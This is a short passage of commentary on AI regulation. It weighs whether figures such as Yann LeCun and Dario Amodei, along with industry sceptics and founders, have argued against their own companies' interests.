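Opponents of regulation have had fewer chances to prove their sincerity, because opposing a rule rarely requires a company to give anything up. A chipmaker would give something up by supporting limits on training, as would an investor in open models by supporting a ban on releasing dangerous ones. Among the well-known sceptics, Yann LeCun comes closest to having gone against his employer's interests, because he expressed his doubts about language models while he worked for Meta. Most of the other sceptics, and most of the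 founders who ask for rules, have held the view that suits their business. Amodei has gone against his company's interests more often than they have, though he also has the most to gain from being believed.
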